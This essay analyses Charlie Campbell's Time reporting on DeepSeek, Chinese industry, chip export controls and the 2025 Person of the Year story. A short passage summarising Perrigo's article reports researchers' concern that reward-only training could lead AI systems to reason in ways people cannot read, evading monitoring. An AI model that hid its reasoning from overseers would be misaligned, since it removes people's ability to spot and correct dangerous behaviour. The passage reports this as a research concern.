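# Charlie Campbell's reporting for Time on Chinese AI, DeepSeek and US-China rivalry

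## Who Charlie Campbell is and what he covered before DeepSeek

Charlie Campbell is an editor at large at Time magazine and has reported on Asia for more than a decade. Since January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that drew worldwide attention, he has written long news features, profiles and interviews on Chinese AI and the rivalry between the United States and China. He doesn't write an opinion column, so readers have to infer his views from which question he treats as central, which evidence he puts first and what he leaves out. His technology reporting from before 2025 provides a baseline for comparison with these later articles.

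### Career

Campbell took an MA at Glasgow University and began reporting for the Argentina Independent in Buenos Aires, according to World Media Group's author profile, *Charlie Campbell*. He then worked for local newspapers in East London and as a travel writer in Thailand before joining The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news organisation in exile. He joined Time in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, also titled *Charlie Campbell*. He started as a reporter and became an associate editor in Hong Kong, where he helped run the website's overnight breaking news while covering Cambodian elections, a Thai coup and the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370.

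Campbell next worked in Beijing, then in Shanghai as East Asia bureau chief. After that he was a senior correspondent in Singapore, covering business, technology and geopolitics across Asia. *Charlie Campbell*, a conference biography from Bay of Bengal Conversation, lists him in the Singapore post.

Charlie Campbell is an editor at large at Time, according to the magazine's page for his article *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). People often still call him Time's China correspondent, probably because of outdated biographies such as the World Economic Forum's, which places him in Beijing, and the World Media Group's, which places him in Shanghai. Time also prints his current title above articles he wrote in 2019, so the archive doesn't show which job he held when he wrote a given piece or when he became editor at large.

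Campbell came to technology as a generalist. Fortune's list of his stories, *Charlie Campbell*, includes 2016 pieces on the architect of China's internet censorship system, whom the system had blocked, and on Chinese gamers who couldn't play Pokémon Go. It also includes stories on a Philippine election, the sale of an Italian football club and, in 2017, the Chinese beer market.

### Technology reporting before 2025

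Campbell wrote a one-paragraph entry on Huawei, the Shenzhen maker of phones and telecom equipment, for Time's 2021 list of influential companies. He wrote that the US government sees Huawei as a Communist Party front out to harvest private data, while the Chinese see it as a model of engineering and give its founder, Ren Zhengfei, the standing of a Steve Jobs. Campbell didn't choose between these views, but he called the firm's size indisputable, noting that it was second in the world in mobile phones, first in telecom equipment and present in more than 170 countries. Washington had banned Huawei's technology and lobbied its allies to do the same, but Campbell judged that the push against the company had "done little to slow its ascent."

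That judgement was shaky when he made it. In August 2020 the US government had restricted Huawei's access to chips from any supplier that used US-controlled equipment or software (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Such rules effectively cut Huawei off from 5G technology, and it returned to the 5G phone business only in 2023, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Campbell was writing about the campaign against Huawei's network equipment, where he had a better case, but his judgement was wrong for phones.

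He had covered Huawei at length two years earlier. *Inside the Controversial Company Helping China Control the Future of the Internet* (Campbell, 2019) opened on a Montana wheat farm whose phone signal came from a tower with Huawei equipment, then moved to Ren's office in Shenzhen. Campbell mainly asked who would win the contest to build 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. He called it "the most consequential fight for global technological supremacy" since the race to the moon, and thought the United States was losing.

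His evidence was mostly commercial. Huawei had 5G contracts with 40 carriers and had shipped more than 70,000 base stations. It was about 18 months ahead of its rivals in rollout capacity, and its equipment typically cost 30% less. No specialist American company could build a 5G network, so American carriers would have to buy from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland. This last point fits poorly with the idea of a race between nations, because a country can have 5G without owning the company that supplies it. Campbell asked several questions about the larger fear, that the next Apple or Microsoft might be Chinese, but gave little evidence for it.

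He gave security almost as much space. He went through the allegations of theft and spying, along with Huawei's denials, and cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. "There is good reason to be wary," he wrote. He also reported that the United States had not proved that Huawei built deliberate back doors into its products, and that a British oversight board had found serious flaws in its software but no evidence of Chinese state interference.

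Campbell's first big AI profile came earlier, in January 2018, when he interviewed Robin Li, co-founder of the search company Baidu, for the cover story of Time's Asian edition. *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'* (Yao, 2018), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the inside headline as "Baidu's Robin Li is Helping China Win the 21st Century." According to Yao, Li argued that China's scale would let Baidu dominate the global AI market because more data makes for a better-trained algorithm. In another part of the interview, quoted by Milestone Magazine (2019), Li told Campbell that Baidu should block whatever is deemed illegal, and that this was how it did business in China.

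State control became Campbell's main subject in November 2019. *The Entire System Is Designed to Suppress Us* (Campbell, 2019) examined what unlimited AI-assisted surveillance does to a society. He started in Chongqing, which had 2.58 million cameras for 15.35 million people, or one for every 5.9 residents. He then went to Xinjiang, the western region where China held an estimated one million people in camps, a figure he attributed to the UN. Police there used a smartphone app that flagged behaviour such as growing a beard or leaving home by the back door. A former detainee, Bakitali Nur, described spending a year in a room with seven other men and four cameras, sitting still on a plastic stool for 17 hours at a time.

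Campbell had some experience of the system himself. When a facial-recognition booth at a market in Hotan struggled with his face, the women in the queue told the operator to let him through because he wasn't a Uighur. He also covered the technology outside China, including police use of it in London, New Delhi and the United States, and an MIT study in which the software identified white men 99% to 100% of the time but women of colour as little as 65% of the time. In this work, he reported extensively on harm from what governments and companies do with AI systems that work roughly as intended, but he didn't take up the separate question of whether people can keep control of a much more capable system.

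Campbell's last major technology feature of this period, published in TIME in autumn 2021, was on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. His main concern was dependence on the company. TSMC held more than half of the made-to-order chip market and, by some estimates, over 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and it was based on an island that China claims and has threatened to invade. Campbell was sceptical of every government that wanted chip plants at home. He described China's best chipmaker, SMIC, as about five years behind "with little hope of catching up," and the American effort as part of "a localization craze driven by politics rather than by science or business."

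### Chips and export controls

Li had trusted in data, but by the time Campbell wrote about TSMC, access to chips had become the tighter constraint, and he has discussed it in nearly everything he has written on China since. Training and running an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and an AI chip, or GPU, does many of them at once. Older or general-purpose chips can do the same work, but at tens to thousands of times the cost, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls AI chips the most important physical input to AI, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of them.

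The feature for TIME uses a calculation to explain why rivals can't easily copy that company. Making a chip takes about 1,500 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about 22% of chips survive all of them (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,500 times). The machines that print the finest patterns cost around $175 million each, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them.

A supply chain this narrow gives governments leverage. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Before 2018, the rules let American firms sell a wide range of semiconductor products and services there. Those sales brought in revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

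The tightening of US export controls began with Huawei in May 2019, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the company and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Suppliers therefore needed a licence to sell them anything covered by the export rules. The bureau cited "reasonable cause to believe" that Huawei had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). Campbell reported at the time that US chipmakers had sold Huawei some $10 billion of components the year before. The bureau later added 46 more affiliates. The August 2020 rule then extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, though other Chinese firms could still place orders.

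On October 7, 2022, the United States extended its controls from one company to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out new licence requirements for advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and limits on what Americans could do to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. The stated reasons were weapons development, military decision-making and human rights abuses. One official said China was using its supercomputing capabilities to surveil its own citizens, the subject of Campbell's 2019 feature. According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, earlier policy had let China advance at a slower pace than the United States, while the new policy aimed in some cases to reduce its existing capabilities.

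The rule applied only to chips that reached limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, complied by making versions of its best products for China with speeds of 400 (the A800) and 300 (the H800), according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips.

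In September 2023, Huawei's new phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre limit set by the controls. SMIC had made it on older machines by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. The processor makes Campbell's view of SMIC two years earlier look too confident, but doesn't refute it, since he had also reported that TSMC was already building a plant for 3-nanometre chips.

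On October 17, 2023, Washington responded with new rules that dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and kept the old performance limit. They also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area of its silicon, so that chipmakers couldn't avoid the rules by selling smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The A800 and H800 were now off the market. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip designers that if they engineered a chip around a new limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

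In a 2024 update to its rules, the United States banned the sale of stacked high-bandwidth memory to China, because fast processors sit idle without it, waiting for data, and only a few firms make it. The update also added 140 companies to the Entity List. CSIS notes that smuggling continued, with some bulk orders above $100 million. These rules were in place when DeepSeek's release made people ask whether they worked.

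### Reading a reporter's framing

The safest evidence of a reporter's outlook is what he writes in his own voice. Campbell himself, not a source, called Chongqing's camera count "frankly Orwellian." The order of his material and his connecting words also help show his outlook. In the Huawei entry, for example, "nonetheless" turns a description of US policy into a judgment of it. Campbell seems to like ending with someone who doesn't share the alarm in the rest of the piece, so a reader who judged him by his final paragraphs would take him to hold the opposite view. The 5G feature closes with the Montana farmer, who isn't especially worried about Huawei, and the surveillance feature closes with a Chongqing shopkeeper who wants more cameras.

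Headlines are poor evidence, because editors often write them. Time's page for the 5G feature has two headlines, one a warning about a company helping China control the internet's future and the other a complaint that the United States is falling behind. The headline on the surveillance feature is a quotation from Bakitali Nur.

Campbell's use of sources is harder to assess, since a reporter can absorb an argument from the person he is profiling. The phrase "localization craze" is Campbell's, but much of the reasoning behind it came from TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who told him that moving chip production would not make supply more resilient and might make it less so. Liu may well have been right, but he ran a company with most of its plants in Taiwan and was building in Arizona under political pressure. Campbell quoted independent specialists who agreed with parts of the case, but nobody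 who made the full argument for building at home. That omission is stronger evidence of his framing than his choice of words.

Eight other reporters in seven cities contributed to the 5G feature, and two to the TSMC one, so a sharp phrase in either could have started with a colleague or an editor. A habit that recurs across several articles, including ones he reported alone, is better evidence of his own approach than any single line. Other writers also covered Chinese AI for Time. *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (Henshall, 2023) explains the October 2023 rules, and *How China Is Advancing in AI Despite U.S. Chip Restrictions* (Booth, 2025) surveys Chinese progress just before DeepSeek's release.

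## DeepSeek and China's industrial rise: his articles of early 2025

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou as an AI research lab less than two years before two models made it famous. V3, released in the last days of December 2024, is a general-purpose language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. R1, released on January 20, 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

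R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several measures of maths and reasoning, according to Time's main story on the release. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that R1 produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

Investors took a week to react. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, erasing a record $589 billion of its value in a day, and the Nasdaq closed down 3%, GZERO Media reported. Investors feared that powerful AI might need fewer chips than expected.

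### Who covered DeepSeek for Time

Journalists other than Campbell wrote Time's first stories about DeepSeek and the politics around it. Booth had covered V3 on January 8. The main R1 story closes with an email address for Billy Perrigo, another Time reporter. Philip Elliott, a senior correspondent, covered the politics in *Future of DeepSeek, Like TikTok, May Come Down to Trump's Whims* (2025).

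Perrigo also wrote *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* (2025) for the February 24 issue. He reported that DeepSeek had rewarded an early version of R1 only for correct answers. The model switched between English and Chinese as it worked, and it solved problems less well when researchers made it keep to one language. Some safety researchers feared that such training could eventually lead AI systems to reason in ways people can't read, which would defeat one of the best methods of spotting dangerous behaviour.

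DeepSeek's own account confirms the facts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes poor readability and language mixing in the early version, R1-Zero, and blames the mixing on a base model that had learned from several languages. DeepSeek's researchers then added a reward for keeping to one language, which caused "a slight degradation" in performance, a phrase from the paper reproduced in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The slight loss is weak evidence that unreadable reasoning works much better, but it does mean that developers give up a little performance for text they can check.

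Anyone who cites this story as a sign of Campbell's interest in AI safety is crediting him with Perrigo's work.

### The entry on Liang Wenfeng

Campbell's first known piece on DeepSeek came in April 2025, when he wrote about its founder for the TIME100, the magazine's annual list of influential people. *Liang Wenfeng* (Campbell, 2025) is a single paragraph of about 200 words. Campbell credits Liang with "crunching data in a more efficient manner" to produce a system comparable to ChatGPT with "just a fraction of the bleeding-edge chips" that Nvidia makes. He also mentions the fall in Nvidia's value, the billions that excitement about DeepSeek added to Chinese and Hong Kong tech stocks, and Liang's path from a tiny village in Guangdong to a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The piece ends with Liang saying that he isn't after a quick profit and wants to help advance the whole field.

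The details are mostly accurate. Campbell rounds Nvidia's $589 billion loss to $600 billion. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) confirms that the meeting with Xi took place in February. Campbell writes that DeepSeek had become the top free app in Apple's US store "by February," but *What is DeepSeek?* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, gives the date as January 27. Campbell's wording is correct but imprecise, and it leaves out that the app reached the top on the same day that Nvidia's shares fell.

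Campbell's entry doesn't mention safety, censorship or the doubts about DeepSeek's costs, all of which Time had already covered. Time's main R1 story reported that the model refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and that some American researchers doubted DeepSeek's figures. Another Time article, on national security, said it was unclear what kind of safety research team the company had. Campbell could also have mentioned, in DeepSeek's favour, that it and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a set of AI safety commitments, as Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* reported.

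These gaps are weak evidence of how Campbell saw the company, because a short tribute has to leave things out. His sentence about the chips is better evidence, because he had room for a word like "reportedly" and left it out.

### What the $6 million covers

The famous cost figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied its GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) by a rental price. The chips were H800s, the slowed-down version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

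| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, including work on human preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumption, and the total moves with it. At $3 an hour, the same training would cost about $8.4 million.

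The count of hours is believable. Pre-training would take about 54 days of continuous work on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the company said this stage took less than two months. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an independent check with a formula that estimates training costs from a model's design. The formula predicts about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3, though it puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it uses a lower price for computing. The count is low because V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so each step of training takes far less calculation than the model's full size suggests.

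People took the figure to cover more than it did. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and the experiments that led to the final design. Because the figure is based on a rental price, it also leaves out the purchase of the chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. That is more than 30 times the published cost of training V3. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist at CSIS, told a House committee in his *Written Testimony* that it is not fair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need.

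The figure also belongs to V3 alone. Time's January stories attached it to R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3's base model further.

The number of chips DeepSeek owned is also disputed. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that it had 50,000 H100s, which the controls barred China from buying. Booth reported that DeepSeek had gathered 10,000 older A100s before the controls began. Both numbers are consistent with the 2,048 chips in the technical report, since a company can train one model on a small part of what it owns. The phrase "a fraction of the chips" is therefore fair if it refers to a single training run, but it has not been shown to be true of DeepSeek as a whole.

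Campbell's wording grew more careful. In April 2025 he stated the fraction as fact. In Time's cover story that December, according to The Global Indian, the company "claimed" to have used less advanced chips and far less computing power. Campbell shared the magazine byline of that story, *Person of the Year*, with Andrew R. Chow and Perrigo. Perrigo's name is also on the sceptical January story, so the caution may not have started with Campbell.

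The next month, *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) described R1 as "purporting" to need a fraction of Nvidia's best chips and called such claims "hotly contested." But the link on those words leads to Perrigo's safety story, which is about how R1 reasons rather than what DeepSeek trained it on.

Later in the same feature, Campbell repeats the $6 million figure without a caveat, next to the tens of billions of dollars that Meta has put into AI. The comparison may come from Zhu Song-chun, an AI professor at Peking University who thinks Silicon Valley's leaders misunderstand the technology, since it appears in a passage about his views. Campbell does not question it, although it compares the cost of computing for one training run with a whole company's investment. He does link the figure to the correct model, V3.

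### The argument of "The Shift East"

Campbell's longest article on Chinese technology in the first half of 2025, *The Shift East* (2025), is about why China leads the world in electric vehicles and which industries it might lead next. He reported it from Shanghai and Hefei for the June 9 issue. He calls it "reductive" to blame subsidies alone. In his view, China combines state support with economies of scale and a fiercely competitive home market, as it did with smartphones, solar panels and 5G. He writes that "the risk for the U.S." is that these advantages will soon let China dominate generative AI, quantum computing and humanoid robots as well.

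*The Shift East* explains fairly precisely how this works. Beijing names an industry as a priority. Cities and provinces then offer incentives, each hoping to build a leading local company, and the money creates a bubble that attracts more companies. When the bubble bursts, most of them fail, and the survivors are lean and quick.

Campbell cites CSIS's estimate that Chinese government support for the electric vehicle industry totaled $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. But he points out that the leading government-supported maker in China in 2020 was Tesla, an American company. If money alone explained the success of Chinese carmakers, Tesla should have gained as much as they did.

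Campbell's main figure for competition is the roughly 52,000 companies connected with electric vehicles that shut down in China in 2023. This may overstate how brutal the competition was, because he doesn't say how many stayed open or started up that year, and "EV-related" is a broad category. The carmaker NIO is a clearer example. Its market value fell from $96.57 billion in January 2021 to $7.53 billion, even though it had shipped a record 221,970 cars the year before the article.

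The best scenes also come from NIO. Its factory in Anhui can make 300,000 cars a year, in 3.5 million possible combinations of features, and deliver a customised one within 10 days. The company broke ground in April 2021 and began mass production 17 months later. Campbell quotes three people from NIO, including its chief executive, but nobody from the companies that closed, so readers learn much more about what the system produced than about what it wasted.

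Campbell writes, without giving a source, that roughly 70% of components are interchangeable between electric vehicles and humanoid robots. That would explain why BYD, Xiaomi, XPeng and other carmakers are moving into robotics. The head of Aerofugia, which is developing flying taxis, told him that its supply chain is the same as that of electric cars. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS linked cars to AI, arguing that modern cars involve a lot of data processing and open paths into other technologies.

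Near the end, Campbell concedes that China suffers from deflation, local government debt, weak consumer spending, falling property values, record youth unemployment and an ageing population. Rules on moving data abroad repel foreign partners, and a trade war threatened exports to the United States worth $438.9 billion a year. He doesn't ask how these economy-wide problems would affect AI. He concludes that "America's days at technology's vanguard might be numbered."

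Campbell mentions safety only in the passage on self-driving taxis. Uber, Ford and General Motors retreated from the business, two of them after collisions, and he uses this to show that American companies face little competition at home. He mentions crashes in China in one bracketed sentence, noting that they hadn't reduced official support, though the government had banned the word "autonomous" from car advertisements. He treats accidents in both countries mainly as something that speeds up or slows down an industry.

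### From cars to AI

The argument is strongest for robots, drones and self-driving taxis. They need motors, batteries and sensors, which China already makes cheaply and in huge numbers. A carmaker can also use its existing suppliers and engineers to build them.

Generative AI has much less in common with a car. In January, Booth had listed generative AI's three ingredients as data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms cross borders easily, but the advanced chips that provide computing power don't. When China wanted electric cars, it could bring in Tesla and learn from it, but Washington forbids the equivalent supplier of AI chips from selling its best products there.

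Chipmaking is also the obvious exception to Campbell's list of successes. It has had state support and an enormous home market, yet in 2021 he wrote that China's best chipmaker had little hope of catching up. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but in 2025 he doesn't explain why the approach that worked for solar panels should now work for processors.

Campbell never mentions DeepSeek in the article, though it would have been a useful test of his account, which it fits only partly. The lab's money came from a hedge fund, not from a city government trying to create a local champion, and Liang reportedly recruited young researchers by promising them hard problems without the aim of profit. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works closely with the US government, told Time there was "a good chance" that the Chinese state was supporting DeepSeek, but this was a suspicion. DeepSeek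 better fits what Campbell says about competition, since its 2024 models were so efficient that they started a price war among Chinese AI companies.

### Whether export controls spur innovation

In "The Shift East," Campbell treats a disputed claim as settled when he writes that "export controls have spurred domestic innovation." He offers three pieces of evidence. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, reportedly reached up to 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at running models. NIO had replaced four Nvidia chips in its cars with two of its own design. Frank Bournois, dean of a business school in Shanghai, told him that the chip shortage was making China develop its own chips faster.

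There was better evidence for his view. Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, trained a model on Nvidia's weaker H20 chips that beat Meta's best model on several tests, and the researcher Ritwik Gupta told Booth that Chinese developers were using better software to get much more out of their hardware. DeepSeek's V3 report also supports it. The H800's main handicap was its slow interconnect, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard on scheduling so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Any large cluster has this problem, so the report can't prove that the controls caused the invention, but the scheduling work closely fits the H800's weakness. Chinese chipmakers also gained as start-ups looked for local suppliers. The German broadcaster DW reported that quarterly revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Nvidia, had risen 14-fold.

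Defenders of the controls accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. Allen told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before Washington banned them in October 2023. They argue that V3 and R1 therefore show what a talented team could do under rules with a large loophole. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Booth that for a year China could buy chips that were "basically as good." He expected the controls to hit harder over time because they mainly limit how many chips China can get. American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048.

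Allen also argued that because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies can adopt them and run them on far more hardware. China, he said, "cannot copy our advantages. At least not any time soon."

The statements of Liang, DeepSeek's founder, are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Campbell's argument that chip scarcity helped the company. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In January 2025 he reportedly told China's premier, Li Qiang, that the company needed more chips. He would have had little reason to ask for them if scarcity had helped DeepSeek on balance.

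The evidence supports a modest version of Campbell's claim, that the shortage pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and sent customers to domestic chipmakers. It doesn't show that China ended up further ahead than it would have been with free access to Nvidia's products. China could still end up further ahead in the long run, since money from a protected market can pay for better Chinese chips, and experts couldn't rule out China overtaking the United States in semiconductors, according to a report that Michigan Public carried in December 2025. The disagreement is over whether the controls hold China back during the years that matter most for AI or its chipmakers catch up first. Campbell doesn't raise that question in "The Shift East," and, as in his TSMC feature, he quotes nobody who makes the full case for the policy he doubts.

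## The Person of the Year cover story of December 2025

Six months after "The Shift East," Campbell returned to the US-China rivalry in a much larger story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (2025), written with Andrew R. Chow and Billy Perrigo. Time's editors give the Person of the Year title to whoever they think shaped the year most, for better or worse. In 2025 they chose the "Architects of AI," the people who design, pay for and run the technology.

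The three writers start with Washington and Beijing, then cover a data centre in Texas, a possible stock-market bubble, lost jobs and the effect of chatbots on lonely and suicidal people. One of the story's five sections is about China, and another opens with Washington's reaction to DeepSeek. The writers call AI arguably "the most consequential tool in great-power competition" since nuclear weapons.

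### Interviews, authorship and business ties

The story draws on dozens of conversations across three continents. Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke to Time for 75 minutes in November 2025. The magazine also interviewed Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, in his Tokyo office, and Robin Li of Baidu, whom Campbell had profiled in 2018. Most of the people on the cover did not speak to Time, according to CBS News in *Time's 2025 Person of the Year goes to "the architects of AI"* (2025).

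The cover shows eight people: Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researcher Fei-Fei Li, who runs a start-up. None of them runs a Chinese company. Robin Li and Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, appear only inside the magazine.

The text doesn't show which author wrote which passage. The scenes in China probably came from Campbell, since the five colleagues credited with extra reporting worked from Washington, London and New York, but that is a guess based on his beat. Style isn't a reliable guide either. The line about nuclear weapons resembles one Campbell wrote about 5G in 2019, which referred to the moon race instead. But in a WNYC radio interview, *Time's 'Person' of the Year*, Chow treated another of the story's grand phrases, about tech leaders who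 "grabbed the wheel of history," as his own.

CBS News also ran a video in which a "Time editor-at-large" explained the choice. Campbell holds that title, but CBS gives no name with the video, so there is no good basis for attributing the remarks to him.

The writers disclose three business ties. Time has an agreement giving OpenAI access to its archives and a content licensing partnership with Amazon. Time's owner, Marc Benioff, runs the software company Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic. Benioff has repeatedly said he stays out of editorial decisions, as Catalini (2025) reported in *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*. On the day of publication, OpenAI's head of global affairs joined Time's chief executive to ring the opening bell at the New York Stock Exchange, according to Deseret News (2025).

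That looks cosy, but it's hard to find any favouritism towards OpenAI in the text. The story's longest account of harm is about a lawsuit against the company. The story is also cool towards Anthropic, which it describes as the lab that "styles itself as the most safety-conscious."

### Why Time chose them, and who objected

Sam Jacobs, the editor in chief, explained the choice in TIME by arguing that nobody had a greater impact in 2025 than the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI," and that opting out was no longer possible. He also listed downsides: energy use, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks that need no human help, and a concentration of power not seen since the Gilded Age. He didn't list the risk of people losing control of the technology.

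Some of the criticism had little to do with AI. The Federalist, in *If Time Magazine Weren't So Corrupt* (2025), argued that the late conservative activist Charlie Kirk was the obvious choice. The aggregator Improve the News summarised a better objection, that Time honoured chief executives over the engineers and researchers who did the work. Everyone on the cover runs a company or a laboratory, which supports that complaint.

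According to a summary by Morin (2025), in *I Am Time Magazine's Person of the Year*, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic made a related joke that everyone is Person of the Year because AI systems learn from what everyone has written. Jacobs had partly conceded this, writing that "our work has trained it and sustained it."

### The race as Washington saw it

The story's account of the race begins with Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who had become one of President Trump's top AI advisers. In Trump's first week back in office, before Krishnan had his official badge, the White House called him in to brief senior officials on DeepSeek. He had spent the past year arguing that the United States had to build as fast as possible and strip away regulation to beat China, and the news about DeepSeek left him feeling both vindicated and alarmed.

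Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, told Time that DeepSeek was "a wake-up call that we needed." According to the article, Trump spent his first week in office scrapping President Biden's more cautious AI policies by executive order and announcing Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI's future models. The Action Plan followed in July and set out how to use AI across government and free companies to build. The administration also gave AI hardware its biggest tariff exemptions, dropped investigations of tech companies, and awarded defence contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google.

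The dates don't fit the impression this order of events gives, that DeepSeek caused the whole programme. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, the day of the inauguration, and Jacobs puts the Stargate announcement on the next day, too soon for anyone to have assembled a $500 billion project in response. Nvidia's shares fell on January 27, after Trump's first week was over.

DeepSeek gave a better argument to people who already wanted to move fast. The writers' most careful claim is only that the news "validated the case for acceleration." DeepSeek's influence on the Action Plan is easier to believe, because the plan came six months later and Ball, who worked on it, said that DeepSeek had set the tone.

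Krishnan and Ball were both on the winning side of the argument inside the administration. The sharpest objection comes several paragraphs later from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who wants to ban minors from using chatbots. He asked, "Is it worth killing our own children to get a leg up on China?" The writers use his remark to show resistance to Trump's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. No one else in the story directly questions whether beating China justifies the harm.

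The writers are unsure how close the race is. They write that DeepSeek's apparent success let China "erase the gap," but also report that Chinese leaders concede a clear American lead in models, chips and private money. Li told Time that China was probably a few years behind on chips but not far behind on models. His assessment fits the rest of the story's evidence better than "erase the gap" does.

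They also call the release "Beijing's Sputnik moment." The term is odd here, since Sputnik shocked the United States rather than the Soviet Union, which launched it, but the writers mean that China's leaders also responded to DeepSeek's success. Xi Jinping pressed other tech executives to follow DeepSeek's example, and a month later Alibaba announced plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years.

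### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

The cover story reports that by 2025 Huawei's chips outperformed the best Nvidia chips that could legally go to China. This is consistent with "The Shift East," which put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at up to 60% of the H100's, because the rules allowed Nvidia to sell only chips weaker than the H100 in China. Huang feared a Chinese rival. White House officials believed the best way to stay ahead was to keep China dependent on American chips a step below the best.

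Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that if China could buy enough from American companies, its programmers would become "addicted to the American technology stack." The stack is the chips and the software used to run them. A company that has built everything on Nvidia's tools has to rewrite much of it to switch to Huawei's.

According to the story, Lutnick's comments "spurred China to ban Nvidia chips altogether." The story cites no Chinese official or document for this claim, which is the weakest in its account. The comments may well have given offence, but Beijing also wanted to depend less on American technology, and Lutnick had in effect announced that Washington wanted China to depend on it more. Beijing's aim still governed its policy a year later, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

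On December 8, three days before the story appeared, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than anything Huawei could offer, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Time presents the decision as a result of the Chinese ban and "a bid to keep the addiction going." The H200 came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main products.

*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms the date and the 25%, but cites a report by The Information that the approval followed intense lobbying by Huang. AsiaOne also mentions the lobbying, along with a summit between Trump and Xi. The cover story reports elsewhere that Trump used access to Nvidia's chips as leverage in trade talks and that Huang was his "late-night phone buddy," but it doesn't connect either fact to the decision. This is a serious omission, because Huang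 was the main interviewee and his company stood to gain.

In January 2026, Washington began judging license applications one by one. It charged the 25% as a tariff, which Nvidia owed when the H200 chips, made by TSMC in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia's sales of licensed chips in China came to $2.4 billion, 25% of which is $600 million.

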